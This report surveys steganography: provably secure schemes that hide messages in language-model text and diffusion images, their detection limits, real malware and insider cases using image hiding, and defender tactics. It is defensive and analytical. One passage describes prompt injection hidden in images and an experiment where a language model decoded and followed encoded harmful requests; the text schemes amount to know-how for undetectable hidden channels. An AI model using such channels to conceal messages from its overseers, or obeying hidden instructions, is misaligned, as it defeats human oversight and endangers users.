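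Meteor, introduced in 2021, was the first practical provably secure scheme for language models, according to *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026). It gives each possible token a range between 0 and 1 as wide as the token's probability, reads freshly encrypted message bits as a binary fraction, and picks the token whose range contains that fraction. The recipient learns only the range, and so can recover only the leading digits shared by every number in it. If two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the second covers the range from 0.6 to 1, where the first binary digit after the point is always 1, so it conveys one bit. The first covers the range from 0 to 0.6, where that digit can be 0 or 1, so it conveys no bits. The average is 0.4 bits per token, against an entropy of 0.97 bits. Meteor discards the remaining information and starts afresh at the next token.

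In Discop, from 2023, the sender and recipient share the random number, and the sender shifts it or leaves it alone depending on the message. In the simplest case, the sender leaves the number alone for a 0 and moves it half the length of the line for a 1, wrapping around to the start if it passes the end. Either way, the likelier token still appears 60% of the time. If the shared number is 0.3, a 0 gives the likelier token and a 1 gives the other, so the recipient learns the bit. If it is 0.05, both bits give the same token, and the sender has to wait for a later choice to send the bit. With these probabilities, the two tokens differ 80% of the time, so Discop carries 0.8 bits per choice on average.

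iMEC, also from 2023, pairs possible message values with tokens so that each token reveals as much as possible about the message while keeping its own probability. The recipient narrows down the message as the text goes on. The pairing takes a lot of computation, and the recipient sometimes recovers wrong bits.

When several possible messages would have led to the same token, SparSamp keeps them all as candidates and uses the next token to choose among them, so partial information isn't wasted. In Wang and colleagues' example of a three-bit message, the first token leaves three of the eight possibilities and the second leaves one.

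Yan and Murawaki's range coding treats the message as one large whole number and narrows the range that contains it with every token. On its own, this would slightly distort the token probabilities. A 16-bit message can take 65,536 values, for example, so a token with a 65% probability cannot be assigned exactly 65% of them. The scheme therefore shifts the number by a fresh random amount at each step, which makes it equally likely to be anywhere in the current range. This removes a distortion of only about 10⁻¹⁴ bits per token with GPT-2, a small language model. The fresh randomness matters more for the security proof, because reusing random digits across tokens could expose a pattern.

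The next table combines ratings from the survey by Yan and colleagues with Yan and Murawaki's GPT-2 measurements. N is the number of candidate tokens, B is the number of bits a scheme hides as one block, and H is the entropy. Where a cell has two figures, the second is for a version that reorders the tokens to save capacity.

| Scheme | Preserves the probabilities exactly | Computing cost per token grows as | Share of entropy used | Bits hidden per second |
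|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meteor | No | N; 2^H × N | 72%; 82% | 950; 25 |
| iMEC | Yes | 2^B × N | 71% | 27 |
| Discop | Yes | N; N log N | 39%; 95% | 218; 44 |
| SparSamp | Yes | 2^B | 97% | 1,268 |
| Range coding | Yes | N; N log N | 100% | 1,555 |

The two newest schemes, range coding and SparSamp, have nearly removed the trade-off between security and capacity. Range coding is not always faster than SparSamp. With the larger model Llama-2-7B, range coding hid 146 bits per second and SparSamp hid 326.

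SparSamp's extra computation per token appears to be constant, as Wang and colleagues say, although *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) suggests that it may depend on the block size. In tests by Wang and colleagues, SparSamp hid 705 bits per second with 32-bit blocks and 706 with 1,023-bit blocks. If the computation were proportional to 2^B, where B is the block size in bits, the longer blocks would have been impossible to process.

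Measurements of Meteor's distortion disagree much more. Yan and Murawaki report an average divergence of 0.041 bits per token for the reordered version on GPT-2, about 36,000 times the 0.0000011 reported by Wang and colleagues. For a 128-bit message, the lower figure means that any detector's error rates must add up to at least 0.997, while the higher figure guarantees a sum of only 0.38 or more. Meteor rounds the probabilities, so different levels of precision may explain the gap. A defender therefore can't tell from a scheme's name alone whether a particular program leaves a trace.

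### What the guarantee leaves out

These proofs compare stego text with ordinary output from the same model, given the same prompt and settings. Wang and colleagues state this aim explicitly: the stego text should match regular AI output, not natural data. Yan and Murawaki put the limitation as an inequality between distances:

distance(real texts, stego texts) ≤ distance(real texts, model output) + distance(model output, stego texts).

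A perfectly secure scheme makes the last term zero and leaves the other one unchanged. *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* (Xiang, Ou and colleagues, 2025) points out that even the most advanced machine-written text still differs statistically from natural text. A detector of AI writing may therefore flag a stego text, but it will flag innocent text from the same model just as often. Such a flag could be enough to arouse suspicion on a forum where everyone writes their own posts, but it isn't evidence of hidden data where people routinely post machine-written text.

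A text can also look out of place because of where it ends. Yan and colleagues note that in current experiments, generation usually stops as soon as the message is complete, often in the middle of a sentence. One of Yan and Murawaki's sample stego texts ends with "The first thing". In their detection tests, they cut the ordinary texts to the same length as the stego texts so the detectors could not use the endings as a clue. SparSamp avoids the problem by letting the model continue with ordinary random choices until the text ends naturally.

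The sender and recipient also have to get the same probabilities from their copies of the model. Rounding can differ between processors, and if a boundary on the line moves from 0.6000 to 0.5999, a number near it may land on a different token. The recipient may then misread the rest of the message. Models run on a company's servers do not always give the same probabilities for the same prompt, according to Yan and colleagues, and many commercial services show users only the text. Most schemes therefore depend on a model that both parties can run themselves. Agreeing on a new prompt for each text also requires another channel, which the parties have to protect.

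Another weakness is that the recipient receives text without the token boundaries. The sender's model may have written "today" as "to" followed by "day", while the recipient's software reads it as a single token and computes the wrong probabilities from that point on. Wang and colleagues counted such ambiguities in 0.67% of 64-bit blocks with Qwen-2.5, 2.49% with GPT-2 and 3.81% with Llama-3. A message of 1,000 bytes needs 125 blocks. If the blocks are independent and the sender takes no precautions, the message has a 43% chance of avoiding any ambiguity with Qwen-2.5 and less than a 1% chance with Llama-3.

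Remedies exist, but they reduce capacity or require more computation. SyncPool groups tokens that could be confused with each other and uses shared random numbers to choose within each group. It guarantees correct recovery without changing the probabilities. But in tests with GPT-2 restricted to its more likely tokens, it reduced SparSamp's use of the available entropy from 95% to 73%. Yan and colleagues say the capacity falls to zero when the model can choose from its entire vocabulary. Another remedy adds short checkpoints to the message so that the recipient can detect a wrong reading and try others. Wang and colleagues needed 4 checkpoint bits for every 60 bits of message, plus extra computation by the recipient. Yan and colleagues consider it an open problem to combine exact probabilities, guaranteed recovery and low overhead.

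Finally, text holds little data. With Llama-3, SparSamp hid 2.66 bits per token. At that rate, the 13 kilobytes that fit in a 512 by 512 pixel image at 0.4 bpp would take nearly 40,000 tokens, the length of a short book. Better models do not necessarily help, because a model that predicts text more accurately has fewer likely tokens to choose from. In Yan and Murawaki's tests, entropy fell from 5.9 bits per token with GPT-2 to 3.5 with Llama-2-7B.

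Another way to achieve zero divergence is to leave the text unchanged. Xiang and colleagues take an existing text and train a language model so that its predictions for certain words in that text encode the message. No detector can find a trace in the text, because nothing in it has changed. But the same text could go with any message, so the information has to reach the recipient through the trained model, which the parties still have to deliver without arousing suspicion.

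### Hiding a text in another of the same length

Norelli and Bronstein (2025), in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, gave up formal guarantees in exchange for capacity. Their method, Calgacus, can hide criticism of a politician in praise of the same politician, with the same number of tokens in both texts. An 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop can encode a paragraph in seconds.

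The model first records the rank of each token in the secret text, meaning whether it was the most likely choice at that point, the second most likely, and so on. It then writes a new text that follows the same sequence of ranks, using a secret prompt to set the subject and style. A recipient who knows the prompt can recover the ranks and, from them, the secret text.

The new text reads naturally only if the secret is itself predictable. Ordinary prose works because it consists mostly of tokens the model ranks highly. When Norelli and Bronstein hid a string of 32 random-looking characters, the result was gibberish. Encrypted data would have the same effect, so the sender cannot follow the usual practice of encrypting the secret before hiding it.

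To test how plausible the results were, they collected 1,000 Reddit posts and comments, cut each to 85 tokens, and computed each one's probability under Llama 3 8B. They chose three, one of average probability and two near the extremes, and hid each in 100 stego texts. The stego texts' probabilities fell within the range of the real posts, but on average they were lower than those of the texts they concealed. The same shift appeared with a different model, Phi-3.

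A warden can look for places where a text avoids an obvious next word. After "Gaius Julius", the model gives "Caesar" a probability of more than 95%, so ordinary generation nearly always picks it. Calgacus picks it only if the secret text has a first-ranked token at that position. In an article from *The Economist*, only about 40% of tokens ranked first. If a token with a probability of 95% appears only 40% of the time, the divergence at that point is at least 0.7 nats, about 35 times the divergence for the choice between 0.6 and 0.4. A few such places could reveal that a text hides a message. Without the secret prompt, the warden has to estimate the probabilities, but "Caesar" is the obvious next word under almost any prompt.

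In principle, a perfectly secure scheme could hide ordinary prose in another text of about the same length, provided a language model predicts the prose about as well as its own output. The model can then compress the prose to roughly as many bits per token as its output can carry as hidden bits.

### Why good test results for text detectors may mislead

Many text schemes are not perfectly secure, and detectors can work against those. Yan and colleagues list 60 text detectors published since 2019. To test a detector, researchers usually take human-written sentences as covers, from film reviews in 43 of the 60 studies, tweets in 46 and news articles in 31. They then give the opening words of these sentences to a language model, which writes the stego texts.

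In this design, all the covers are human-written and all the stego texts are machine-written, so a detector can succeed by recognising machine writing rather than hidden data. Such a detector might transfer well to a new coding scheme or language model, because the new stego texts are also machine-written, but it would also flag every innocent text that a model wrote. Yan and Murawaki, and Wang and colleagues, removed this clue by using ordinary output from the same model as covers. Their schemes were perfectly secure, so their results don't show how well detectors would do against weaker schemes when the covers come from the same model.

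Detectors would probably lose accuracy in such a test, because coding schemes distort the probabilities in different ways. A scheme that picks only from the eight likeliest tokens never uses a rare word, while one that applies a prefix code to a much larger vocabulary can use rare words too often. A detector trained on the first scheme would learn to associate a lack of rare words with hidden messages, and might then rate texts from the second as less likely to hide a message than genuine covers. The same reversal caused F5 detectors to fail on −F5.

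Always choosing likely words makes a text read smoothly but also makes it statistically unusual. For this reason, Yan and Murawaki warn that text a model can predict more easily isn't necessarily better hidden.

Changing the language model could reduce a detector's accuracy even more. GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B differ in entropy by 2.4 bits per token, while arithmetic coding, an early, nearly perfectly secure scheme, causes a divergence of about 0.002 bits per token on GPT-2. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that a new generator can change the statistics of text far more than hiding data does. The problem resembles cover-source mismatch in images. A change of subject, such as from film reviews to tweets, adds another mismatch.

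Several of the 60 detectors address changes of domain, for instance by looking for features that stay the same across domains or by adjusting the detector during testing. It is hard to compare how much performance they recover because studies use different datasets, language models and measures. Yan and colleagues report each result as published and say that a common benchmark is still needed. Text therefore has no firm equivalent of the method-by-method error tables that exist for images.

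The survey also finds that detectors have lagged behind hiding methods in adopting large language models. Most recent generative schemes work with any such model, but only five of the 60 detectors can use one for detection. Four of these require further training of the model, and the fifth prompts ChatGPT with up to 32 labelled examples to classify a new sentence. Larger models might well detect subtle distortions that older detectors miss, but they can't detect a scheme that leaves no trace.

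### Images from diffusion models

The same principle applies to images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Wang and colleagues used SparSamp in the last step of a diffusion model that generates faces, where the program chooses each value from 256 brightness levels. SparSamp hid 2.33 bits in each eight-bit value, far more than the 0.4 bits per pixel common in tests of altered photographs.

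SparSamp's advantage comes from its exact sampling, not from the diffusion model itself. CRoSS also uses a diffusion model, and XuNet detected it perfectly after training on examples. Wang and colleagues ran their trained detectors only on text, so for images the claim that SparSamp is hard to detect rests on the proof. As with text, a detector of AI-generated content can still flag the result, and the recipient needs the exact values that the sender produced. JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploaded pictures, would alter those values and probably destroy the message.

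## What do these hidden channels mean for cybersecurity?

Security researchers worry about three uses of steganography. Malware can fetch code or commands hidden in pictures, employees can smuggle documents past security filters, and people can exchange forbidden material in images that look harmless to a moderator. There are documented cases of the first two, but the methods used are far cruder than those in the research literature.

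### Malware that reads pictures

TerminalFix, a campaign that Microsoft (2026) described in August, starts on hacked websites that show visitors a fake "verify you are human" test. The page copies a command to the visitor's clipboard, with instructions to paste it into a Windows command window. Doing so installs a program that downloads three PNG images. The pixel values of one image hold a complete program, and the other two each hold half of a code library. The malware extracts and joins the pieces, deletes the images and surveys the organisation's network. It then opens a connection that lets the attacker reach other computers through the infected one. Microsoft did not observe what happened after that, but warns that attackers typically use such access to steal data and deploy ransomware.

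ClickFix attacks trick people into pasting a command. According to Malwarebytes' *TerminalFix looks like ClickFix, but delivers a very different payload*, other ClickFix campaigns had already hidden code in images. Huntress' *ClickFix Gets Creative* analysed one in November 2025. Some victims saw a fake robot check, and others saw a full-screen imitation of a Windows update. Code hidden in a PNG image installed LummaC2 or Rhadamanthys, which both steal information from the infected computer.

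Pictures can also carry commands. Sun and colleagues cite malware that extracted its instructions from memes posted on Twitter. They also cite espionage campaigns that hid code in pictures stored on cloud services, so that fetching it looked like ordinary image traffic.

Hiding code in a picture mainly helps the attacker because filters that check downloads for programs find only a picture. Huntress notes that this helps the code evade signature-based detection, which searches files for byte sequences from known malware. But the picture does not give the attacker access to the computer. In both ClickFix campaigns, the victim had already run the attacker's command, and the resulting malware extracted the hidden code.

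Defenders therefore have chances to notice the attack without analysing the images. The alerts that Microsoft lists for TerminalFix respond to the pasted command, a trusted program loading an unexpected library, new scheduled tasks, unusual searches of the company directory and the outgoing connection.

In the Huntress case, an image detector on the company's network would have had no image to examine, because the PNG arrived encrypted inside another program, which decrypted it in memory. That program also contained the key, so Huntress could decrypt the image, work out the extraction method and write its own version.

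In the prisoners' problem, the recipient keeps the key and the warden sees only the letters. But malware has to bring the extraction method and any key to the victim's computer, or fetch them later. An analyst who captures the malware can often recover both and no longer needs statistics to find the payload.

### Documents sent past the filters

Companies use data-loss prevention software to check outgoing messages and files for confidential material. In one well-documented case, Xiaoqing Zheng, a turbine engineer at General Electric (GE), was accused of trying to get around such controls. Crowell & Moring's *Two Men Indicted for Alleged Theft of GE Trade Secrets* notes that GE prohibited USB drives. According to the indictment, Zheng emailed himself company secrets hidden in a picture of a sunset in 2017.

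In July 2018, according to the indictment, Zheng put 40 encrypted files into another picture and emailed it to a personal account with the subject line "Nice view to keep". Internet and Technology Law notes that routine email monitoring would have shown only a photograph of a sunset. A jury later convicted Zheng of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, and he was sentenced to 24 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *Former GE Power Engineer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Economic Espionage*).

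The US Department of Justice's *New York Man Charged With Theft of Trade Secrets* called Zheng's method "elaborate and sophisticated". Commenters on Schneier's *Real-World Steganography* (2023) who had read the criminal complaint were less impressed. They said Zheng simply added the encrypted data to the end of the image file, which took about ten minutes with ordinary command-line tools.

GE caught Zheng, an engineer, after finding about 400 encrypted files on his computer in late 2017 and installing monitoring software, which recorded both the hiding procedure and the password. Because the company was already watching him, it did not need to find the picture among its emails.

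SC Magazine reports a similar allegation against a software engineer at a financial services company. The FBI said he had hidden the company's code in PDF files, including personal tax and immigration documents on his work computer.

### Forbidden material on platforms

There is much less evidence that people use steganography to evade content moderation. Sun and colleagues designed their benchmark partly around this threat, and their results show that the technique can work, but they do not describe a specific case of its use on a real platform.

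Hiding is also of little use for spreading propaganda, because other users see only the harmless picture unless they have the matching recovery network and know which images to run through it. The technique suits people who have already agreed to exchange forbidden material and want to host it on a platform without the operator knowing. The hidden data must still survive whatever processing the platform applies to uploads.

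### What security reports call steganography

Security companies use the word "steganography" broadly. Malwarebytes' *New ClickFix wave infects users with hidden malware in images* applies it to any technique that hides a secret message in something that does not immediately arouse suspicion. That is a reasonable everyday meaning, but it covers several techniques that need different detectors.

| What the attacker does | Effect on the picture | What can reveal it |
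|---|---|---|
| Stores data in pixel values or JPEG coefficients | Changes its statistics, sometimes visibly | Statistical steganalysis |
| Adds data after the end of the image | None | A check of the file's structure |
| Scrambles program code to make it hard to read | No picture is necessary | Analysis of the code or its behaviour |
| Writes instructions for an AI system in the picture | Adds readable or faint text | Text recognition and limits on what the AI may do |

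A JPEG file contains a marker for the end of the image, and viewing software normally ignores anything after it. Stevens (2025), in *A JPEG With A Payload*, examined a malicious JPEG with data after this marker for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks online attacks. A colleague had already written about the file in a post titled "More Steganography!". A tool that lists the parts of a JPEG file immediately showed the extra data, a Windows program written out as text.

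An image detector such as SRNet could not have found that program, however well it had learned to handle unfamiliar methods, because it receives only the decoded pixels, and data added after the end of the image does not change them. The same applies to the GE picture if the readers' account is right. Even the most advanced pixel-based detectors would therefore miss this form of hiding, which is the simplest, but a basic check of the file would find it.

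One even cruder campaign used a file called sysupdate.jpeg that contained only a script and no picture. Attackers also often scramble their code, but for a different purpose. The program that Huntress analysed called 10,000 empty functions in a row before doing anything harmful, which wastes an analyst's time but does not disguise the program as something else.

Prompt injection adds to the confusion. An attacker places instructions in material that an AI system will read, hoping the system will follow them. Sood (2026), in *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG*, reports that researchers used a harmless-looking picture to get AI coding assistants to expose sensitive data. "Hidden" in such a headline may mean that the text was small, faint or somewhere a person would not look. In that case, the AI system reads the text directly, without a key or an extraction step, and a detector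 trained to find altered pixel statistics would not be expected to flag the picture.

Some attacks on AI systems do hide their instructions. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers encoded harmful requests in innocent-looking images and added error correction so that a language model could recover them. The model then followed the requests. This kind of attack requires a model that can decode the hidden message, which an attack in readable text does not.

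The broad use of the word "steganography" also makes it hard to judge how common each technique is. An analyst at the SANS Internet Storm Center calls steganography "very common" in malware loaders, programs that fetch or unpack further malware, written for Microsoft's .NET platform. SC Media's *Multi-stage PureRAT campaign harnesses PNGs for fileless execution* describes another recent example, found by Trellix researchers, in which PNG files carried a program encoded as text. Such reports show that attackers often use image files to carry code, but not how often they alter an image's statistics.

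### How sophisticated are the observed methods?

Even the attackers who use pixel values make little effort to keep a picture statistically normal. In the Huntress case, code replaced the entire red channel, with one byte in each pixel's red value. That is a payload of 8 bits per pixel (bpp), while most of the classical experiments used 0.4 bpp or less.

Program code stored as pixel values should be easy to detect. In an ordinary photograph, a pixel's red value is usually close to those of its neighbours and related to its own green and blue values. Program code has neither property, so even the simple differences between neighbouring pixels that SPAM measures should look abnormal. The change can also be visible without any measurement. Splunk's *Picture Paints a Thousand Codes* shows two pixelated images from a loader for Quasar, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer.

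Attackers have a practical reason to store more data in each pixel, because programs are large. A 1-megabyte program contains 8 million bits, so at 0.4 bits per pixel it would need an image of 20 million pixels. At one byte per pixel, it fits in an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If nobody will look at the image or test its statistics, the attacker gains nothing by hiding the data more carefully.

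Commands are much smaller. A 100-character command takes up 800 bits, or about 0.003 bpp in a 512 by 512 pixel image. Even at a payload more than thirty times as large, the SRNets that Wu and Wang trained on the same hiding method they were tested on were wrong at least a quarter of the time. A competent attacker could therefore use a classical content-adaptive method to send short commands with little risk that an image detector would catch them. An employee could smuggle out a password or an encryption key in the same way.

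No account of the incidents described here mentions deep hiding or generative steganography. They may still be in use, since cases come to light only when the hiding fails or something else reveals it. This bias is probably modest for malware, because the victim's computer has to run the extraction program, and an analyst who captured the malware would probably notice a neural network built to recover data from pictures. Two people who exchange pictures using their own computers leave no such program for the defender to find, so the lack of known cases is much weaker evidence that such people don't use these methods.

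AI-related malware in general shows a similar gap between experiments and attacks. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, McBroom (2026) analysed 405 samples that involved AI, from programs that only borrowed an AI brand to ones that language models wrote or directed. Only 12, about 3%, had appeared on computers protected by Palo Alto Networks, the security company behind the study. The rest were mostly experiments, security tests and researchers' submissions. The count covers only one company's customers and excludes malware its products missed. AI is also developing so fast that the figure may soon be out of date.

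### What generative models make easier

Someone who wants to use a hiding network no longer has to design one. Researchers publish the code for many methods, and sometimes the trained networks too. CRoSS needs no training because it uses an existing image generator. Language models can also help an attacker with limited programming skills turn a published method into a working tool.

A newly generated picture also has no original for a defender to compare it with. This matters little to someone who can take a private photograph with a phone, but it would help an automated operation that needs thousands of different pictures.

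Deep hiding also offers much larger payloads, but they are of little use for malware because recovery is only approximate. With DeepMIH, the most accurate image-hiding method in the benchmark, the recovered values were off by about 0.7 brightness levels on average. Nobody would see that in a photograph, but a program with so many wrong bytes would not run.

The networks that hide text are not reliable enough either. With cover images from ALASKA#2, SteganoGAN recovered 79% of messages exactly, while HiDDeN and RoSteALS recovered none. CLPSTNet recovered 98.3%, but these messages were short instructions. At that rate, a program split into 100 parts of that length would arrive intact only about 18% of the time, assuming errors in the parts are independent. Error-correcting codes can repair such damage, but they leave less room for the message. Storing bytes directly in a PNG avoids the problem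 because the format preserves them exactly.

New variants are probably the more serious problem for defenders. A sender can retrain a hiding network on different pictures, adjust its design or switch to another image generator. For text, the sender can change the language model, and a scheme that samples words with exactly the right probabilities leaves no trace. An organisation whose detector was trained on older methods may need new training examples for each variant.

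### What the two sides pay

Sun and colleagues measured how long the methods in their benchmark took to train and to process one image.

| | Training | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Most image-hiding networks | 13.5 to 56.7 hours | about 3 to 60 milliseconds |
| DeepMIH | 153 hours | 59 milliseconds |
| CRoSS | none | about 24 seconds |
| Text-hiding methods | under 1 hour to about 14 hours | 2.4 to over 300 milliseconds |
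| Detectors | 0.2 to 0.5 hours | mostly 1.3 to 1.5 milliseconds |

They conclude that defenders have a massive advantage in computing costs, which is true for checking images. At 1.5 milliseconds each, a billion images would take about 17 days on one processor, or about one day on 17. A large platform could easily afford this, though investigating the false alarms would cost far more.

The comparison of training times is less convincing, because it leaves out the time needed to make the detector's training examples. Producing CRoSS versions of all 7,200 ALASKA#2 images in the benchmark, at 24 seconds each, would take about 47 hours, while training the detector takes under half an hour or so. If the sender has trained a private version of DeepMIH, a defender who wants to imitate it may also have to train one for 153 hours. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that obtaining representative examples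 may become the defender's main burden when the method is unknown.

The time these methods take is also less of an obstacle for the sender than it appears. Training DeepMIH takes a little over six days, but the sender only has to do it once and can then hide data in as many images as needed. The 24 seconds that CRoSS takes would hardly matter to someone who sends a few pictures a day.

A sender can download a trained hiding network instead of training one, but the defender can download the same network and produce examples with exactly the same traces. A sender who wants to leave unfamiliar traces has to train a private version or find a method the defender has overlooked. We don't know how different a private version has to be, because the benchmark did not test retraining a hiding network separately from changing the covers.

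### How much should defenders worry?

For most organisations, better hiding methods would change the malware threat only slightly. An attacker still has to persuade someone to run a command or find another way in, and the malware still has to act on the computer, where other security tools can notice it. A recovery network would also be one more suspicious thing to install. That alone would not stop a determined attacker, since the TerminalFix malware downloaded an entire copy of the programming language Python from its official website. But attackers have little reason to use harder methods while they can get past the filters by storing data directly in pixel values or adding it to the end of a file.

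Attackers might change their methods if many organisations began to test images for obvious signs of hidden data. Designers of hiding methods responded to each new detector in the laboratory, and criminals could draw on their published work. Checking files for crude hiding is still worthwhile, because it would force attackers to choose between smaller payloads and less reliable recovery.

The concern is stronger for employees and accomplices, who can extract the data on a computer that the defender never sees. An employee may need to send only a small amount of valuable information, which a content-adaptive method could hide well. But the employee first has to obtain the documents and hide them, usually on a work computer. GE's monitoring recorded these steps, and would have done so however well the picture concealed the files.

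Steganography also has legitimate uses, which detectors cannot distinguish from harmful ones. Sun and colleagues mention military communication, protecting patients' information in medical images, and copyright watermarks. It can also help journalists and dissidents where the authorities block or punish encrypted messages. Like Simmons's prisoners, they may be able to communicate safely only through messages that look ordinary.

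An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate a file, not proof of wrongdoing. A detector that helps a company find stolen documents could also help a government find dissidents. Restricting hiding tools would probably harm dissidents more than the attackers in these cases, who could hide data with a few lines of code or an ordinary command-line tool.

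## What can a defender do without knowing the embedding method?

Very few files contain hidden data in most places where anyone would look for it, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than hits. Suppose a million images pass through a company's network, and 100 of them carry data hidden with HUGO. The company screens them with the five-method detector that Butora and Fridrich trained without HUGO. The detector misses 67% of the HUGO images, so it finds about 33 of the 100. It also flags 5.9% of the innocent images, or about 59,000, so only about one alert in 1,800 is correct.

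For half of the alerts to be right, the 33 hits could come with at most 33 false alarms, which is a false-alarm rate of 0.0033%, or one cover in 30,000. The company could reach this rate by raising the threshold, but it would lose the hits too. In the linear model, HUGO images score about 1.1 standard deviations above the cover average on this network, and the new threshold would be 4 standard deviations above that average. The network would then catch about 0.2% of HUGO images, and probably none of the 100. Even a detector trained on HUGO would find only about six. These figures are rough because real scores do not follow a bell curve so far from the average.

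Laboratory accuracy does not reveal the problem, because test sets usually contain as many stego images as covers. The same network is about 95% accurate on a balanced set of covers and images with ±1 embedding, yet it would raise 59,000 false alarms in the company's traffic. A program that labels every image a cover would be 99.99% accurate on that traffic without detecting any stego images.

Ordinary test sets are also too small to measure such a low rate. Butora and Fridrich tested on 5,000 covers. If a detector flagged none of them, the analyst could be 95% confident only that its false-alarm rate was below about 0.06%, or 600 per million. To establish a rate below one in 30,000, the analyst would need about 90,000 covers with no false alarms.

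The same detector is much more useful once other evidence has narrowed the search. If a suspect's computer holds 1,000 images and 100 of them carry HUGO payloads, it flags about 33 of those 100 and about 53 of the 900 covers, so nearly four in ten alerts are correct.

### Testing a detector before relying on it

A defender who expects unfamiliar methods should test the detector on methods that played no part in training it or choosing its settings. The test should leave out whole families of methods in turn, because a detector that does well on close relatives of its training methods may still fail on others. Butora and Fridrich's networks lost little when they had to detect WOW after training on S-UNIWARD and two other adaptive methods, but some of the same networks missed most ±1 images. The defender should look at the worst result as well as the average. Comparing each result with that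 of a detector dedicated to the method, at the same false-alarm rate, shows whether the detector transfers poorly or the method is hard to detect.

The defender needs to test the detector separately on different covers, keeping the hiding method unchanged. The best source of covers is the traffic that the detector will screen. A few unnoticed stego images in that traffic do little harm, since they can only make the false-alarm rate look higher than it is. The defender can then set the detection threshold so that staff can investigate all the false alarms, and measure the miss rate at that threshold.

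Training can also favour a low false-alarm rate. In an example from Butora and Fridrich, a network learns to detect two hiding methods from batches in which half the images are covers. Doubling the weight of errors on covers has the same effect as raising their share to two thirds. Like a higher threshold, this usually causes more misses.

If a detector can leave images unclassified, its evaluation should report the share it leaves unclassified as well as its error rates, because it could avoid every error by classifying nothing. Pevný's pair of one-class detectors left 54% of pictures from unfamiliar photographers unclassified. At that rate, 540,000 of a million images would be left, too many to inspect by hand, so the defender needs an automatic way to handle them.

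### Learning from the tools people use

A defender can also reduce the number of unfamiliar methods by studying real hiding tools. In *Tackling Android Stego Apps in the Wild*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) examined seven apps from Google's app store, only three of which had public source code. They worked out how each app hid data and modified the apps to process images in bulk. From photographs taken with three phone models, they produced 273,650 stego images and the matching covers.

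The covers were the hardest part to obtain. Several apps shrink a photograph before hiding anything in it, so the true cover is the shrunken version, not the user's original. A detector trained on originals and finished stego images could learn to recognise shrinking instead of hidden data. Chen and colleagues avoided this by making the apps save each picture just before embedding.

Most of the apps used much cruder methods than those in the research literature, and some used unusual ones. One app stored its message in the transparency values of a PNG file. A detector that receives only greyscale pixels, such as SRNet, could not find it.

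Several apps also left a signature, a fixed string that tells the recipient's copy of the app where the message begins or ends. For three apps, a check for the signature found all 42,100 stego images and raised no false alarms on 159,980 other images. Screening a million images requires an error rate about this low. The shortest of the three signatures had 24 bits in known positions, which random data would match about once in 17 million images.

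A fourth app marked the end of its message with only eight bits, in no fixed position. Almost any image contains that pattern somewhere by chance, so the check flagged 99.77% of the other images.

For apps without a usable signature, Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on rich-model statistics. On PixelKnot, which uses a variant of F5, the average error ranged from 0.3% to 7.6% when training and test images came from the same phone model. When the training images came only from the other two models, the error rose to 40.0% for the Samsung phone and 35.7% for the OnePlus but stayed at 1.3% for the Google Pixel.

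The payload size used in training also affected the error. With images from the Pixel, a classifier trained on files filled to 20% of capacity had an error of 49.6% on files filled to 5%. One trained at 5% had an error below 8% at every payload tested, so small payloads were the safer choice for training.

Chen and colleagues left for later work the question of whether a detector trained on one app could detect images made with another. Their approach makes unknown methods known, and it helps only with tools the defender can obtain. Once the defender has a tool, a few examples may be enough to train a detector. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that 50 pairs of cover and stego images from a hiding network can be enough to train an effective detector for that network. Even CRoSS, which takes 24 seconds per image, could produce 50 in 20 minutes.

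### Removing the payload without looking for it

The defender can also process every file so that any hidden data becomes unreadable. This avoids false alarms because the defender does not have to decide which files are suspicious, but innocent files are all processed too.

The mildest defense rebuilds the file without changing the picture, to remove anything hidden outside the image data. JPEG files have room for extra data in several places besides the end. These include the reserved and application segments described in *Stegomalware* (2021), a survey of malware hidden in images and other media. An attacker can also build a polyglot, a single file that is valid in two formats, such as an image that is also a script.

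*On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) introduces a tool that opens an image and writes only what is needed to display it into a new file. The tool removed the second file from all 392 image polyglots tested, whereas a set of search rules had found only 82% of polyglots. The paper advises running the tool in isolation, because a malicious image could exploit a flaw in the software that opens it. Rebuilding the image would have removed the program Stevens found after the end of a JPEG. But it would not remove code stored in a PNG's pixel values, as in the TerminalFix attack, if the new file is also a PNG.

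A defender can try to destroy a payload in the pixels with ordinary processing such as JPEG compression, shrinking or blurring. This works quite well against deep hiding, possibly because these operations discard fine detail first. Liu and colleagues compared 83,050 stego images from 11 hiding networks with their covers and found that most of the networks put the payload mainly in medium and fine detail.

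Sun and colleagues shrank stego images to three quarters of their size and enlarged them again. For several methods, the hidden picture recovered afterward was typically off by 80 to 130 brightness levels out of 255, so little of it survived. With hidden text, no method recovered any message exactly after either resizing or JPEG compression. Sharpening did less damage.

*Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways* (Frants and Agaian, 2025) tests several treatments against Pulsar, which hides data in the random choices of a diffusion model and adds error correction. The paper's own treatment adds a little noise to the image, uses a diffusion model to calculate which small change would most disrupt the removal of that noise, makes that change, and then removes the noise. A second version adjusts the three colours of each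 pixel together to avoid coloured speckles.

The table gives results for 64 images of 256 by 256 pixels. The typical change is calculated from the reported signal-to-noise ratio.

| Treatment | Payloads counted as destroyed | Wrong bits | Typical change, in brightness levels | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 28.8% | 0 | 0.3 ms |
| Adding and removing noise only | 7.8% | 47.0% | 0.8 | 28 ms |
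| Slight blur | 12.5% | 47.1% | 3.1 | 2 ms |
| Shrinking by an eighth and enlarging | 59.4% | 48.2% | 3.9 | 2 ms |
| JPEG at quality 90 | 89.1% | 48.5% | 1.7 | 2 ms |
| JPEG at quality 70 | 100% | 49.3% | 3.4 | 2 ms |
| Strong blur | 100% | 49.0% | 7.7 | 2 ms |
| Frants and Agaian, first version | 100% | 49.5% | 1.6 | 83 ms |
| Frants and Agaian, colour version | 98.4% | 48.6% | 1.2 | 83 ms |

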